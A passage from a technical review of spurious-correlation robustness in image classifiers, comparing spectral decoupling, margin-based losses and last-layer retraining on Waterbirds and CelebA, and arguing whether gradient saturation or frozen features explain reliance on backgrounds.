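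This variant treats the two classes differently, much as class balancing does, and class balancing alone produced a 22-point gain in 2023 experiments by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar. Part of the 43-point gain may therefore come from the network predicting "blond" more often, without any change in how it uses gender.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* reports an independent test that found a much smaller gain. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs. The training settings and the epoch were chosen by accuracy on validation images, using either worst-group accuracy or average accuracy with both classes counted equally.

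| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group selection | CelebA, worst-group selection | Waterbirds, class-average selection | CelebA, class-average selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| Marg-log | 78.2% | 82.8% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 79.4% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 81.1% | 74.5% | 76.7% |

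With worst-group selection, spectral decoupling gains about 9 points on CelebA instead of 43. Its accuracy is similar in both studies, but the better-tuned ERM network reaches 72.8%. That baseline is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points across the two runs. These experiments again used separate parameters for the two classes.

Early stopping makes these results weak evidence about saturation. The best ERM network on CelebA came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and strong weight decay, when its training loss was still about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups. Its gradients had not vanished, so saturation cannot explain why the margin-control networks did better. The paper suggests that the large learning rate and weight decay had themselves kept the margins from growing.

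A linear experiment in the same paper suggests that poor test accuracy comes from the solution that training approaches. The data had 1,000 examples, 300 inputs, a majority share of 0.9 and a spurious input ten times as large as the core input. After 50,000 epochs with the logistic loss, the training loss was about one billionth, but accuracy was below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed. The σ-damp loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy.

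The paper proves that the max-margin classifier can rely more on the spurious input than on the core input in data of this kind. But when there are fewer inputs than examples, only a classifier that uses the core input alone can give every training example the same margin. Larger gradients under the logistic loss would only bring the classifier closer to the max-margin solution. The paper therefore attributes the success of spectral decoupling to equal margins. It also notes that the penalty works in this linear task even though an assumption in the original theory of gradient starvation fails there.

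Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s without regularization on a 2% subset of CelebA that included only 33 blond men, and continued past 100% training accuracy. Over ten runs, the polynomial loss with group weights gave significantly higher average accuracy than cross-entropy with the same weights on a test set with 180 images from each group. Squaring the weights helped further under the polynomial loss but made little difference under cross-entropy. The weighted polynomial loss also had the best worst-group accuracy of the losses they compared without group DRO.

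This is good evidence that the shape of the loss at large margins affects the final network. It does not show that a spurious weight shrank late in training, because the group weights acted from the first step. The polynomial loss may have preserved an early benefit that cross-entropy gradually lost. Below a margin of 1, the polynomial loss is about 3.2 times the logistic loss, so early training may have differed too.

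### Switching the loss after zero training error

All these losses except flooding act well before zero training error. The penalty in spectral decoupling usually applies from the first step. A threshold such as u = 3 affects the easiest majority examples long before the network has fitted the last minority example. Any gain may therefore come from the network learning to rely less on the background early in training.

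A cleaner test would train a network with cross-entropy until its loss has saturated, save a checkpoint, and continue from there in three ways:

1. with the same loss and learning rate;
2. with the same loss, but with a learning rate that rises as the loss falls;
3. with spectral decoupling.

Raising the learning rate, as Lyu and Li did on MNIST, compensates for small gradients without changing the loss. If small gradients were the only obstacle, the relative spurious weight should fall both with a higher learning rate and under spectral decoupling. If it fell only under spectral decoupling, that would suggest that the new loss helped by changing the solution that training approaches.

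In the saturated linear classifier from earlier, with a = 10, b = 5 and p = 0.95, the spurious weight b took about 916,000 time units to fall from 5 to 2 under the exponential loss. After a switch to spectral decoupling with λ = 0.01, the same fall would take about 28 units. b would reach zero about 62 units after the switch, or 620 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, then fall to −0.6 and slowly return to zero. It overshoots because the majority examples count 19 times as much in the loss as the minority examples, so their margins reach the new target first.

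A real network might not respond this way if it has memorized its minority images. Memorization can give these images the same margin as majority images even when the network relies heavily on the background. The penalty then lowers all the margins together and puts little pressure on the spurious weight in particular. If worst-group accuracy stayed flat after the switch, memorization would explain the result as well as freezing would.

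None of the loss experiments above includes this test. The closest is the Colored MNIST experiment in *Gradient Starvation*. Pezeshki and colleagues turned on the penalty at step 450 of 2,000, around the time ordinary overfitting began. With the color correlation reversed at test time, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 23.7% for ERM. However, a quarter of the training labels were wrong, and even ERM ended with only 91.1% training accuracy, so the penalty almost certainly started before training error reached zero. They also tuned the settings, including the switching step, on the test data.

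The penalty did not remove the color feature either. On blank images that contained only the reversed color, both networks were correct 9.4% of the time, so both still followed color. The network with the penalty was less confident on these images, and when a digit was also present, the digit's shape usually outweighed the color, so the relative spurious weight fell. Complete removal was unlikely with these data, because color agreed with the noisy training labels about 85% of the time and digit shape only 75%.

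### Retraining the last layer as a restart

Last-layer retraining restores the gradient without changing the shape of the loss. It discards the old last layer, so if the new weights start at zero, every example starts with a margin of zero and a gradient factor of 0.5.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fitted a new last layer on validation images, with the same number from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights accounts for about 5 points of the gain on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. The rest seems to fit the freezing argument, since the reliance on the background largely disappears once the gradients are large again. But balancing the groups and using images that the network had not been trained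 on may also have contributed.

To isolate the effect of group balance, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and also gave the held-out images to the comparison ERM networks. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out images were better balanced than the original training set, and accuracy fell when they were less balanced. At a given ratio, a retrained network performed much like an ERM network trained at that ratio from the start, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds.

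They found the same pattern with the standard group proportions. Without class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM on both Waterbirds and CelebA. They held out 20% of the training images for Waterbirds. Earlier studies had often used the official validation set, whose better group balance explains part of their gains.

A new last layer trained with the original group proportions relied on the background about as much as the original layer had, even though the bird features were available from its first step and it started with large gradients. Training the new layer on imbalanced groups could produce about the same reliance even in a network first trained on balanced groups. The spurious weight in the last layer is therefore more than a remnant of early training, since otherwise the new layer should have relied less on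 the background. This agrees with the linear model, in which the group proportions determine the value that b approaches.

The new layer could also have learned the background early and then saturated before it could correct the weight. Hill and colleagues' convergence measurements show that such a layer remains far from the max-margin solution even after a long run, so their result does not show where unlimited training would lead. It does rule out the possibility that the reliance depends on the particular history of the original last layer.

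### Whether the features themselves are frozen

A defender of the freezing argument can reply that only the last layer was new. It could rely on the background only because the earlier layers, which kept their weights, still represented it. Those layers might have stopped representing the background if their gradients had not vanished.

If the features are frozen, missing bird features are probably not the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of majority-group images, then tested them on the same birds against a plain gray background.

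| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Majority share 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Majority share 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any minority examples recognized birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the simplifying assumption that the score is a core contribution plus a spurious one.

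However, the features seem to retain traces of memorization. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on the original training images, sampling each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was only 76.5% on Waterbirds and 56.1% on CelebA. When they sampled validation images the same way, it was 89.2% and 67.7%. Large gradients and equal group weights therefore helped much less when the earlier layers had already been trained on the same images.

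A further comparison on CelebA supports this explanation. Retraining the last layer on equally sized groups of training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% when the earlier layers had been trained on the images of blond men, and 89.0% when they had not. In a similar comparison on Waterbirds, the features of minority training images had a visibly different distribution from those of minority test images. A new last layer can fit such training images without learning what it needs to classify the test images.

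Kirichenko and colleagues also reset more of the network and retrained those layers on group-balanced validation images:

| Layers reset | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Reinitializing more layers did not improve worst-group accuracy. This is only weak evidence against frozen features, because the balanced sets were small, and the Waterbirds set's roughly 500 images were too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. The last-layer result was also high, which left little room for improvement.

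A better test would reset only the last layer and then train all layers on the original images. The new layer would raise the loss and send large gradients back into the old features. Researchers could then check whether the background becomes harder to predict from those features than it was at the checkpoint. Resetting the whole network before training on the same images would not settle the question, since that is just another ERM run.
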